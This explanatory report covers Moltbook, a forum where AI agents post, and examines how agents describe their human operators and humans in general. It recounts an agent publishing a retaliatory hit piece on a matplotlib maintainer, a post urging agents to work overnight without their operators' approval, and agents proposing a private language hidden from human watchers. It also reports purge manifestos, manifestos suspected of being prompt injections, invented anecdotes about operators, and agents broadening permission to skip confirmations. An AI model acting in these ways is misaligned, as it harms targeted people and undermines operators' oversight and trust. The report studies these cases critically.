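# How AI agents talk about their human operators on agent-only social networks

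## Moltbook and how an agent comes to post there

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Only software may post, comment and vote, while people may only watch. An agent here is a large language model with tools, memory and a schedule, so that it can act without a person prompting each step. Most agents on Moltbook are personal assistants that handle email, files and similar chores for the person who installed them. This report calls that person the agent's operator, but agents on the site usually write "my human".

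Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it took its present name on 30 January, and the forum's name comes from Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on the operator's machine. It sends text to a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, carries out the commands the model writes, and connects to messaging apps so that the operator can text the agent like any other contact. Because it runs locally, it can also open and manage the operator's files (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). An agent may therefore have a lot of information about its operator.

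Matt Schlicht, whom Neowin identifies as chief executive of Octane AI, started Moltbook. Huamani reports that Schlicht wanted his agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent built a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". Schlicht has said that AI wrote all of the code.

Posts on Moltbook go into topic communities called submolts, after Reddit's subreddits. Some are technical, while others, such as humanwatching and blesstheirhearts, have names that suggest talk about people. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) lists humanwatching among the social submolts.

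### The making of one post

An agent joins Moltbook because its human operator sends it there. The operator copies a one-line message from the homepage and gives it to the agent. The message, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, links to SKILL.md, the site's instruction file. The agent downloads the file, registers an account and sends a claim link to the operator, who confirms ownership by posting on X.

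By then the operator has already made choices that affect everything the agent will write, including which model it uses and what goes in SOUL.md, a text file that sets the agent's persona, tone and limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes SOUL.md alongside AGENTS.md, which holds the general operating rules. The default principles in SOUL.md are bland ("be genuinely helpful", "have opinions"), according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), but an operator can replace them with anything, including a grudge against humanity. These files stay on the operator's machine, so someone who reads a bitter post on Moltbook cannot check there whether the operator asked for bitterness.

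Posting starts with OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timer that by default fires every 30 minutes and prompts the agent to work through a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md. Joining Moltbook adds an entry to that checklist. At launch, the entry was an instruction to fetch a second checklist from moltbook.com and follow it if four hours or more had passed since the last visit. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compares 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and finds that the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.

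Whoever runs Moltbook can rewrite the remote checklist for every agent that fetches it. An agent's operator can change the local checklist or the timer, or bypass the timer by messaging the agent to post now. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave their agents a 20-minute timer and a custom seven-step checklist, and restarted some sessions by hand. Agents also follow the schedule less closely than the files suggest. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis by Eziz that did not find the four-hour cycle reliably in posting patterns.

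The model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw has to supply it with SOUL.md, the operating rules, recent logs and Moltbook's instructions, SKILL.md. SKILL.md is mostly a technical manual, but it also suggests topics. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes "share something you helped your human with today", along with suggestions to ask for advice on a tricky problem and to start a discussion about agent life. An agent that writes a fond story about "my human" may therefore be following a suggestion in Moltbook's file, without any prompting from its operator or any particular tendency in the model to write such stories.

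Next the agent requests the feed. The posts are added to the same text as the instructions, and the model's output depends on all of it. Votes affect which posts rank high, so other agents influence what this one reads, as does any person who has got a post into the feed.

The agent "decides" to post only in the sense that the model generates text containing a command to post, which OpenClaw then runs. The wording of the checklist seems to matter a lot here. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that advice to upvote good posts had little visible effect while it was in SKILL.md. After it became an explicit checklist item, the share of comments with an upvote rose, but only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The same revision, around 1 March, added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop directly to that line. This is plausible,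 but Moltbook rewrote the whole checklist at once, and the data stop four days after the archived copy that shows the new version.

To publish, the agent sends a title, text and the name of a submolt to the site's programming interface, with a secret key that identifies the account. Every code example in the archived files uses the submolt "general", and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 63% of all posts there. Nearly two thirds of the posts in "general" are automated messages for minting crypto tokens, so any percentage "of all posts" includes a large number of these messages. The interface accepts the same request from anyone who holds the key, so an operator can type and send a post without using the model.

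Afterwards the agent may write a note to memory. OpenClaw keeps daily logs, and the agent reads today's and yesterday's at the start of a session. MEMORY.md holds longer-term facts and preferences, but OpenClaw loads it only in private sessions. The operator can edit any of these files. Accounts differ on how much memory Moltbook agents have. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* describes the memory files as optional and usually incomplete, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents with no persistent memory across sessions. A post about what "my human" always does could therefore be based on months of notes, two days of logs, or no record of earlier sessions.

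### From launch to late 2026

TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* dates the launch to 28 January, but *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which uses a download of the site's first three and a half days, reports one post from 27 January. The download also contains 44 posts from the 28th and about 400 from the 29th. The site then caught wide attention, and on 30 January alone agents published some 7,400 posts and 57,600 comments. That day they also created 4,464 of the 4,532 submolts in the download, most of which never received a post.

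The next day, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* dates the first message to the site's maintainer to 21:48 UTC on 31 January and the final fix to 01:00 on 1 February. Until the flaw was fixed, an outsider could post as any agent, which makes it harder to establish who wrote the early posts. Moltbook went offline and reset all keys, so operators had to reconnect their agents themselves. The site restarted on 3 February.

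The length of the outage is unclear. Li puts it at 44 hours, which fits a start on 1 February. But the paper's methods section dates the start to 17:35 UTC on 31 January, which would make it about 68 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February, when the site should have been down for much of the time whichever start date is right.

Moltbook added more rules through February, including limits on what an account could do in its first 24 hours and a ban on crypto promotion in "general". To keep people out, it also began requiring accounts to solve a maths puzzle in scrambled text before their posts become visible. The puzzle is quick for a language model and slow for a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues date this check to 25 February, but it may be older, since a news site described such a puzzle on 18 February and 60% of posts from the week before the 25th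 already carry a "verified" status. The check is easy to get around because, as *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out, a person can solve the puzzle by hand or pass it to a model.

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, TechRadar reports. Agents kept posting on the forum in the second half of 2026, but sign-ups had nearly stalled. The site claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents at the sale and 2.9 million in early June, of which it listed about 207,000 as verified by a human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by Garcia, Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin (2026, revised in October), analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

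### How many agents there are

The large totals count registrations, and at the end of January people could create accounts in an automated loop with no rate limit. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Probably few owners had close to that many, because Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million includes those accounts, the rest average about 30 per owner.

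Far fewer accounts wrote anything. Holtz found 6,159 that had posted or commented by the morning of 31 January. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts 38,830 accounts with at least one post by 8 February, excluding posts that recur word for word more than 1,000 times.

| What the figure counts | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | about 1.5 million | around 31 January | Wiz |
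| Human owners of those accounts | about 17,000 | around 31 January | Wiz |
| Accounts with a post or comment | 6,159 | to 31 January | Holtz |
| Accounts with a post | 38,830 | to 8 February | *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* |
| Accounts with a post | 120,811 | to 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| X accounts linked to agent profiles | 106,916 | to 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |

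The last row seems hard to reconcile with the 17,000 owners, especially because nearly every one of those X accounts links to exactly one agent. Part of the gap is due to Moltbook's growth in the five weeks between the two counts. Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner also includes every registered account, even the large number that never posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has no bot farms and consists of independent pairs of one human and one agent. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because one person can open several X accounts, and 71% of the linked ones have a default picture and an empty bio.

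Active accounts also vary widely in how much they post. Of the 55,932 accounts in Li's collection, which runs to 10 February, 82% posted fewer than five times. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that among agents with at least five posts or comments by 9 March, 93% had stopped posting and commenting at least two days before that date. Most agents on Moltbook were active only briefly, so a small number of busy accounts can dominate any count of posts.

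### My operator, operators, humans

Talk about people on Moltbook comes in three sizes, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The smallest statement is about the agent's own operator. One post that Willison quotes begins "TIL my human gave me hands" and describes how the operator had connected a phone for the agent to control. Whether or not the story is true, it concerns one named man and one phone, and the agent's files could in principle support it.

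A general statement about operators, such as "The people who run us never read the logs," covers everyone who runs an agent. In early 2026, operators were an unusual group of people willing to install experimental software and give it access to their files and messages. An agent deals directly with one or a few operators and knows about the rest mainly from other agents' posts.

"Humans are careless" is about people in general, including the billions who have never run an agent. It could mean that all humans are careless, that most are, or that only some are.

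Agents on Moltbook usually call their operators "humans," which makes the word ambiguous. When an agent writes that humans never say thank you, it may mean people who use agents or the whole species, and often only the surrounding text shows which. A keyword search for "human" returns posts that use the word in any of these senses.

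## Individual posts about operators and humans, and who wrote them

The best-known posts about humans date from Moltbook's first week, when people shared screenshots of them on X. Reporters and bloggers then picked out the funny and alarming ones. A post chosen this way is evidence that posts like it exist, but not of how common they are. Readers can seldom tell from it why an agent, or a person behind the agent, wrote it.

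Nearly all of these posts follow a familiar form. CNA's commentary *Are AI bots on Moltbook plotting a Marxist revolution* argues that every Moltbook post represents a genre the models know from the online writing in their training data, especially Reddit. The genre affects how a post portrays people, since a workplace complaint needs an unreasonable boss and a manifesto needs an oppressor, whatever the agent's operator is like.

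### Complaints and jokes about one operator

One complaint drew more than two million views on X. An agent says its human asked for a summary of a 47-page PDF. The agent compared the file with three other documents and wrote a summary with headings, key insights and a list of actions, and the human asked whether it could be shorter. The agent ends by saying it is now mass-deleting its memory files. Afisha Daily, a Russian outlet that printed the post in translation, took it from the X user @legeonite and names no agent or submolt. No copy has been found on Moltbook, so nobody can trace the post to the site or say how other agents replied. It may be a real post that later disappeared, or a person's joke about agents.

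The complaint concerns one man and one document, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made a similar complaint about humans in general. Someone asked it for a message to the agents on Moltbook, and it praised their complaints about dull tasks and added, "Humans love making us summarize PDFs". The blogger Scott Alexander prints the message in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) and believes it is real because it is so boring. It is unclear whether Grok had seen the complaint about the 47-page document.

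The post "Anyone know how to sell your human?" is a parody of a classified advertisement. According to Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans*, the agent says it is asking for a friend, admits that the friend is itself, and lists its human's features along with "special offers". The post contains almost no information about the operator. The newspaper doesn't name the agent or quote any replies.

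A third post is a confession whose title ends "We Still Don't Know Why". The agent writes that it spent about US$1,100 of its human's money on tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and has no memory of doing so. Here the operator is the one harmed, and the "we" in the title puts agent and operator on the same side. The post has since disappeared from the site. The CNA commentary places it in the "I screwed up" genre, common on Reddit, and suggests that the agent may have made up the story to have something to post. It notes that Moltbook tells agents to post and engage but doesn't tell them to be truthful.

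Other posts mention the operator only in passing. Baxter, in *There's a new 'Reddit for AIs', with no humans allowed*, quotes an introduction by an agent called Fred_OC, whose human works in weather derivatives and helps snow-removal contractors hedge against the weather. Fred_OC says its job is to make money and protect its human's time, and that it was "born about 15 minutes ago". An agent that new has had few dealings with its operator, so the operator almost certainly supplied the description in the setup files or the first few messages, even if the model chose the words.

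### Fond stories, and what operators said about them

The submolt blesstheirhearts collects affectionate stories about operators. Alexander called it his favourite in an earlier post, Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, and checked one of its stories, in which an agent called Emma described an experience from "last year". He was sceptical because he dated OpenClaw's first release to the end of December, so an agent could have had almost no experiences from that year. Steinberger had actually published it in November, but that still left little of the year. Other agents doubted the story too. Emma then claimed that the human had confirmed it on Reddit, and Alexander found the comment. It was eight months old, answered a question about unexpected ways AI had helped people, and gave the assistant's name as Emma.

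So a person had told this story long before Moltbook opened. Because the Reddit comment is older than OpenClaw, the agent must have got the story second-hand rather than remembered it. It may have come from the comment, or from notes the operator had carried over from an earlier assistant. Alexander also wondered whether the operator had suggested the post, and said he was baffled.

His other checks had mixed results. He found a tweet that one agent had mentioned. Ainun Najib, an Indonesian operator whose agent reminded the family to pray, had tweeted about the agent meeting another Indonesian's agent. When somebody asked the person behind a different post whether its story was true, he answered "We don't talk about it" with laughing emojis. One invented story nearly fooled Alexander. An agent thanked another for a tip that, it said, had ended its habit of spending weeks debating software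 architecture. He realised that no model could work on such a question for weeks, and that agents of this type had existed for only a few weeks.

*No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) quotes the plainest denial, from an operator whose agent had posted about a conversation with "its human". He wrote that the conversation never happened and that the agent had never interacted with him. This is strong evidence that the story was false, since he was the other party to the supposed conversation. He also guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook weren't real, but one agent's post is too little evidence for that figure. His denial means that a model can write a specific, plausible report about its operator when nothing of the kind happened. An agent that then drew a lesson about humans from such a story would be basing it on an invented event.

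Impostors also write fond posts. An account named Grok posted about its love for Elon Musk, and the real Grok account on X had confirmed that the Moltbook account was its own. Alexander thought the post was obviously fake, because Grok lacks the software that an agent needs to post on Moltbook. Someone eventually admitted to arranging it through "an exploit". Alexander guesses that a person may just have asked Grok on X to repeat the verification message, which would have satisfied Moltbook's ownership check as designed even though Grok didn't write the post.

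Alexander concludes that operators' involvement varies widely, from telling the agent to post whatever it likes to handing it a finished text. He doubts that people dictated everything, because comments appeared too quickly. When he asked his own copy of Claude to take part, it wrote comments much like the rest. This is good evidence that a model can produce such material without dictation, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular post.

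He also searched X for the instructions operators had given their agents, but found only four people or agents willing to talk about them. Most of the instructions were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". As he notes, four is a small number, and people who admit to their prompts may differ from those who don't. But an instruction like this would be enough to explain many of the posts in this section, because an agent told to go viral has a reason to complain about its human even if nothing has gone wrong between them.

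### Advice to agents, and "the humans" who watch

"The Nightly Build: Why you should ship while your human sleeps" is a productivity post that advises other agents to stop waiting for a prompt and build something useful overnight without asking. "If it's bad, they'll revert it," its author writes. "Your human" means any agent's operator, so the post assumes that operators in general will put up with work they didn't request and undo what they dislike. The passages in the Hindustan Times offer no evidence for this. Another agent replied "stealing this" and added that its human had just approved a nightly routine. That agent seems to have asked for permission, which the post advised against. The newspaper doesn't name the post's author, and no operator has confirmed either agent's story.

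The agent eudaemon_0 complained in a long post, "The humans are screenshotting us", that people were sharing agents' conversations on social media as proof of an AI conspiracy. People were in fact doing this. "The humans" here are the people watching Moltbook, many of whom run no agent, and not the author's operator or operators as a group. A reader who sees only the title could also mistake the phrase for a reference to the whole species. TechRadar's *We are AI agents* lists a similar line from another post, "The humans are curating our narrative for us", among the creepiest things on the site, though the line is fairly mundane if read as a remark about spectators choosing which screenshots to share.

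According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the screenshot complaint led other agents to propose an "agent-only language for private communication". Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, wrote on X that he had looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two of them to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and said the third was "a post that doesn't exist". Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reproduces his statement. Brown adds that the bot behind a proposal for a new language belonged to a man who had an AI-to-AI messaging app to sell.

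Stewart opened his statement by warning that a lot of the Moltbook material was fake, and he told Fortune (2026) that the site's content was likely "some combination" that included human writing. He checked three screenshots, all extremely popular and about secrecy. None is a complaint about an operator, and less popular posts may have a different origin. It is also hard to prove that a post never existed, because a deleted post would be missing too. Brown is more cautious and writes that one post "may have never existed".

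A link to a marketing account is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show who wrote the post. Alexander found a similar link for eudaemon_0, whose human had made its favourite messaging app. He took this mainly as a case of "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control. His reading is plausible, because an agent that helps build a messaging app probably has many notes about messaging and could bring up private channels without being told to. Whether or not the human directed the post, its subject came from one operator's business, so it is poor evidence that agents in general want to hide from people.

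### Manifestos against humans

"THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" condemns humans as a species, saying that "humans are failures" and consist of "rot and greed", and calls for a purge. The agent had apparently disappeared from Moltbook by the time the Hindustan Times reported on the post, so there is no profile to link to an operator. The report quotes no replies.

A post of this type ranked high on the site. *Welcome to Moltbook*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the top posts on Saturday 31 January and sums up the ninth as "Hey baby, wanna kill all humans?" It doesn't give a title, so the post may or may not be the purge manifesto. The ranking isn't good evidence of what agents think about humanity. Four of the eight posts above it promoted crypto coins. The top post, in which an agent called Shellraiser declared itself king, received 316,416 upvotes, and Alexander believes the agent's operator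 had found a way to manufacture votes.

More manifestos appeared on 3 February, which Baxter describes as attempts to persuade agents to break free from their humans. An agent called CrabbyPatty, which tracks spam on Moltbook, replied that three agents had posted liberation manifestos that day and that all three sounded like "the same prompt injection". A prompt injection is a text that someone plants so that a model reading it will treat it as an instruction. CrabbyPatty objected to one manifesto for calling collaboration an illusion and urging agents to have their own agendas. The reply shows that at least one agent was suspicious of this kind of post, but it proves nothing about who wrote the three texts, because CrabbyPatty had only their wording to go on. Moltbook had fixed its database flaw by then, so an operator's instruction or a planted text is a more likely source for these manifestos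 than an intruder.

The Daily Dot reports that an X user, @KookCapitalLLC, claimed responsibility for one such post and published screenshots of how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The user took this as proof that everything on Moltbook was people posting through the back end. One staged post can't prove that, but it does make it unsafe to assume that an agent thought up any given manifesto by itself. Complex reports that Li's forensic study of the site traced none of six viral phenomena to a clearly autonomous agent.

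The quoted lines of the purge manifesto are sweeping generalizations that mention no particular operator, task or incident. They sound more like the villain of a science-fiction story than like lessons from one bad human. The manifesto is the most hostile post in this section, and it has the least visible connection to the experience of working for somebody.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A case from outside Moltbook is much better documented, because the target, the agent and the operator all published accounts of it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code that, by the agent's own measurement, made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The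 Shamblog, 2026) that matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution. In his second article, he adds that he had written up this task specifically as an exercise for beginners.

On 11 February the agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. It had searched Shambaugh's record and found speed improvements of his own that the project had accepted, and it called him a hypocrite. It wrote that he had rejected the code because AI threatened him and he wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". A second post with the same date, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists lessons, the first being that "Some contributors will block AI submissions regardless of technical merit". The agent also planned to record future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

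The agent generalised from one person, but not very far. It wrote about "some contributors" on the basis of a single refusal, and its first post refers to "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh", as if he were one of a type. But a claim about "some" people is weak, and neither the second post nor the passages Shambaugh quotes from the first contain a claim about humans as a whole. The agent also asks projects to accept good code from anyone, "human or AI".

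The agent's worse mistake was to attribute the decision to Shambaugh's insecurity, when he had applied a rule that covers every agent working without a human. Shambaugh was also a stranger to the agent, so the case provides little evidence of how agents describe the people they work for.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. In a statement that The Shamblog reprints, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it in advance. The statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not". The operator claims to have sent mostly replies of five to ten words, such as an instruction to answer comments without asking first. After the attack, the operator told the agent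 that it "should act more professional".

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down when it is right and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. Some lines have spelling mistakes typical of a human author. The agent may have written others, since OpenClaw lets an agent edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. The agent spent some time on Moltbook early on, so posts there might have influenced any edits it made, but nobody can test this without a history of the file.

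The strongest evidence on authorship is in Shambaugh's third article on The Shamblog, which analyzes the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. A person typing everything by hand would have had to sleep. The pattern can't rule out one short instruction from the operator at the crucial moment, however. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, personally estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His estimates rest partly on an anonymous statement that nobody can verify.

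Even with a personality file, an operator's statement and days of activity data, Shambaugh puts the chance that a person was behind the attack at one in four. The reports on the Moltbook posts contain far less evidence of who wrote them.

| Case | Genre | Whom it is about | Replies from agents | What is known of the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47-page PDF | workplace complaint | one operator | unknown | known only from X; no trace on Moltbook |
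| "Anyone know how to sell your human?" | parody advertisement | one operator | none reported | unknown |
| US$1.1k in tokens | confession | one operator | none reported | unknown; post deleted, story possibly invented |
| Emma's story | affectionate anecdote | one operator | doubt | a person told the story on Reddit eight months earlier |
| Conversation with "its human" | anecdote | one operator | none reported | operator says that it never happened |
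| "The Nightly Build" | productivity advice | operators in general | one agent adopts the idea | unknown |
| "The humans are screenshotting us" | complaint | people watching Moltbook | proposals for a private language | eudaemon_0, whose operator made a messaging app |
| "TOTAL PURGE" | manifesto | all humans | none reported | unknown; account apparently deleted |
| Three manifestos of 3 February | manifesto | agents' humans | one agent suspects prompt injection | unknown |
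| Plan to "overthrow humanity" | manifesto | all humans | none reported | an X user says they directed the bot |
| Attack on Shambaugh (outside Moltbook) | denunciation | one maintainer, then "some contributors" | none reported | MJ Rathbun; operator denies ordering it |

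## What can be inferred about humans from one operator

Suppose an agent's operator keeps asking for shorter summaries, and the agent posts that humans don't read. To get from the operator to humans, the agent needs four premises:

1. The operator really did ask for shorter summaries.
2. The requests reflect a lasting habit, and not a busy week or a badly written document.
3. The operator is typical of people who run agents.
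4. People who run agents are typical of people in general.

Even the premise about what happened can fail. One Moltbook operator denied that a conversation his agent described had ever taken place.

There is good evidence that agents misjudge their operators' habits. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave models small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Of the 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction. They were too broad by about two levels on average, on a five-level scale from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

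Careless note-taking is only part of the problem. Even with the raw transcript of what the user said, two Claude models skipped a necessary check in 10% to 60% of high-stakes test episodes, depending on the model and the task, compared with less than 1% with no memory. In all these cases the agent wrongly extended a request to new situations, but the memory was still about one user. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether agents go on to make claims about people in general.

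An agent also sees its operator only while the operator is using it. A request to cut a 47-page PDF to three lines therefore doesn't show that the operator dislikes reading, since the same person may spend the evening with a novel.

The two premises about typicality matter more for some traits than for others. One operator is enough to illustrate that humans need sleep, because biology gives independent reasons to think people hardly differ in this. But people differ a lot in patience, politeness and how much they read, which are the traits agents complain about.

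### A sample of one person

A thousand interactions with one person provide less evidence about humans than interactions with a thousand different people, because interactions with the same person resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

Say the agent scores every interaction for curtness, and the scores have variance v. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If each pair of scores has correlation r, the variance of the average grows to (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). An independent sample of size m would have variance v/m, so setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

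effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 1,000 and r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2. The value of r is assumed for illustration. The effective size would be about 10 if r were 0.1, and about 1.1 if r were 0.9. More interactions with the same person hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r.

When r is 0.5, one operator can count as two observations. Half of the variation in curtness comes from differences between people, and half from one person's good and bad days. A thousand interactions average out the good and bad days, so the agent ends up knowing its operator very well, but it learns only about as much about people in general as it would from a single brief exchange with each of two strangers.

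The agent can't work out r from its own records either, because it would need records of at least two people to estimate how much people differ.

A single operator can support weaker claims, such as "some humans ask for shorter summaries." The model behind the agent has also learned about people from an enormous amount of text, so a broader claim like "humans forget" may be true and well supported even though one operator is not enough evidence for it.

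### Why pooling reports doesn't repair the sample

Agents on Moltbook read one another's posts, so perhaps they could combine what they know. If 1,000 agents each had a different operator and 1,000 interactions, with r still at 0.5, their combined reports would be worth about 2,000 independent observations. That would be enough for a respectable survey of humans, but only if the operators were typical people and the reports were independent.

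Early operators were not typical, and were probably more technical and more tolerant of risk than most people. Studying more of them gives a more precise estimate of what such operators are like, but doesn't make them more representative of people in general. The posts also cover only some of what operators do. A request for a shorter summary gives an agent more to complain about than a summary the operator read and filed, while Moltbook's suggestion to share something "you helped your human with today" favours pleasant stories.

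The reports aren't independent, because one person may run many agents, and some accounts write far more than others. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, which annotates Moltbook sentences about humans, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) calculated an effective number of authors, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each account's share of the sentences. The nearly 11,000 sentences that generalise about humans were equivalent to the output of 251 accounts writing equal amounts. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that a handful of busy accounts doesn't explain their results, but 251 is far fewer than 11,000, and it counts accounts rather than operators.

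Agents also repeat one another's words. Xu and colleagues found 36 posts that used labels such as "meatbags" for humans and received comments. Under 11 of them, a commenter used a label of the same type. This is weak evidence of copying, since anyone replying to a post is likely to repeat its words. But a complaint about humans is not independent evidence if the agent writing it has just read ten others. Many agents also run on the same few models, so their reports may share a bias unrelated to their operators.

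Even slight dependence between reports greatly reduces the evidence they provide. If 1,000 agents each give one report, and the correlation between any two reports is only 0.05, the same formula shows that the 1,000 reports are worth about 20 independent ones.

### "Humans forget": claims with no stated quantity

The conclusion so far, "humans don't read", doesn't specify how many humans it covers. It is a generic claim, a statement about a kind that gives no quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example that "all" and "most" are possible answers to "How many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" is not.

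The number of cases doesn't determine whether a generic is true. Most people accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% do. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, and that we accept them based on very few cases when the property is striking or dangerous.

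Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, tested how people use generics about invented animals. Some participants learned that, for example, 30% of "lorches" had purple feathers, and judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. Others heard only the generic and estimated the percentage. Their estimates averaged about 95%, while the first group accepted generics at percentages averaging about 70%, and some people accepted them at 10%. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, found an equally large gap for generics about invented groups of people in four studies with 665 participants.

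A statement like "humans forget" could turn a weak inference into a strong belief. An agent can acceptably write it after a few bad experiences, but a reader takes it to cover nearly everybody. If the reader then repeats the claim, others can't tell from the wording how little evidence it was based on.

Other kinds of statements show the gap too, not just generics. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, review experiments by Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal that challenge the averaging in the original study. "At least one rhino has four legs" is true at every percentage from 1 to 100, so averaging the percentages at which people accept it would give about 50%, although one rhino in a hundred is enough to make it true. When Reuter and colleagues asked for the minimum percentage instead, they found a gap for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually" as well.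 An agent that wrote "most humans forget" could therefore mislead its readers in a similar way.

Reuter and colleagues also found that speakers who want to inform their listeners tend to choose wording that implies roughly the right percentage, while speakers whose goals conflict with their listeners' choose wording that exaggerates when that helps them. An agent whose operator told it to go viral is probably more like the second group.

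Leslie's point about danger seems to matter for claims such as "humans are a threat", but the evidence for it is mixed. Cimpian and colleagues found that people accept generics about dangerous animals more readily. Neufeld and colleagues cite a later study in which dangerous properties had no such effect for groups of people. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found an effect of danger in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, but they think earlier work may have overestimated its size.

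All of these participants were people, but the readers on Moltbook are language models. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to rate generics. The models recognised which properties were striking, but this had almost no influence on whether they accepted a sentence. Their acceptance depended mostly on whether they judged the sentence factually true. So a model is probably no more likely to accept a claim about humans just because it is alarming. However, a model that would reject a claim in a test may still write it in a manifesto.

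The models did resemble people in weighing how common a property is against how well it distinguishes the kind. Abassy and colleagues reproduce an equation that earlier researchers fitted to people's ratings:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Here A is the acceptability rating, from −3 to +3, and P is how common the property is, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to this kind rather than similar ones, from −3 to +3. If a property has P = 30 and doesn't distinguish the kind (C = 0), the predicted rating is −0.6, a mild rejection. With the same P and C = 2, it is +1.1.

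This may matter on a forum of agents, where it is natural to compare humans with agents rather than with other animals. Slow replies and forgotten files distinguish humans from agents quite well, even if only a minority of people are slow or forgetful. The equation then predicts that "humans are slow" will sound acceptable on less evidence there than in a conversation among people. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies used agents as the comparison.

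A model may also write in generics out of habit. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared summaries of medical articles by models and by experts. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models. In the models' summaries of abstracts, the most common change was from a quantified statement to a generic one. Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and Claude models showed the tendency least. But if current models still have the habit, an agent could turn "my human forgot twice" into "humans forget" without having concluded anything about humans in general.

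### Four explanations of a sentence about humans

An agent that writes "humans never read the logs" may have generalised from its operator. Xu and colleagues list such generalisation among the risks of agent societies, but their data are posts, which don't show how any operator behaved. The memory experiments make this explanation more plausible because they show agents generalising what they learn from one user, but they don't establish whether agents go further and apply it to everyone else.

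The sentence may instead come from the model's training text, which includes many complaints about bosses and customers, and science fiction in which machines turn on their makers. In that case, an operator need not have done anything to prompt it. Fred_OC was about 15 minutes old when it introduced itself, and an agent that new could write a fluent complaint about humans from its training alone. The purge manifesto, which mentions no incident, fits this explanation better than induction.

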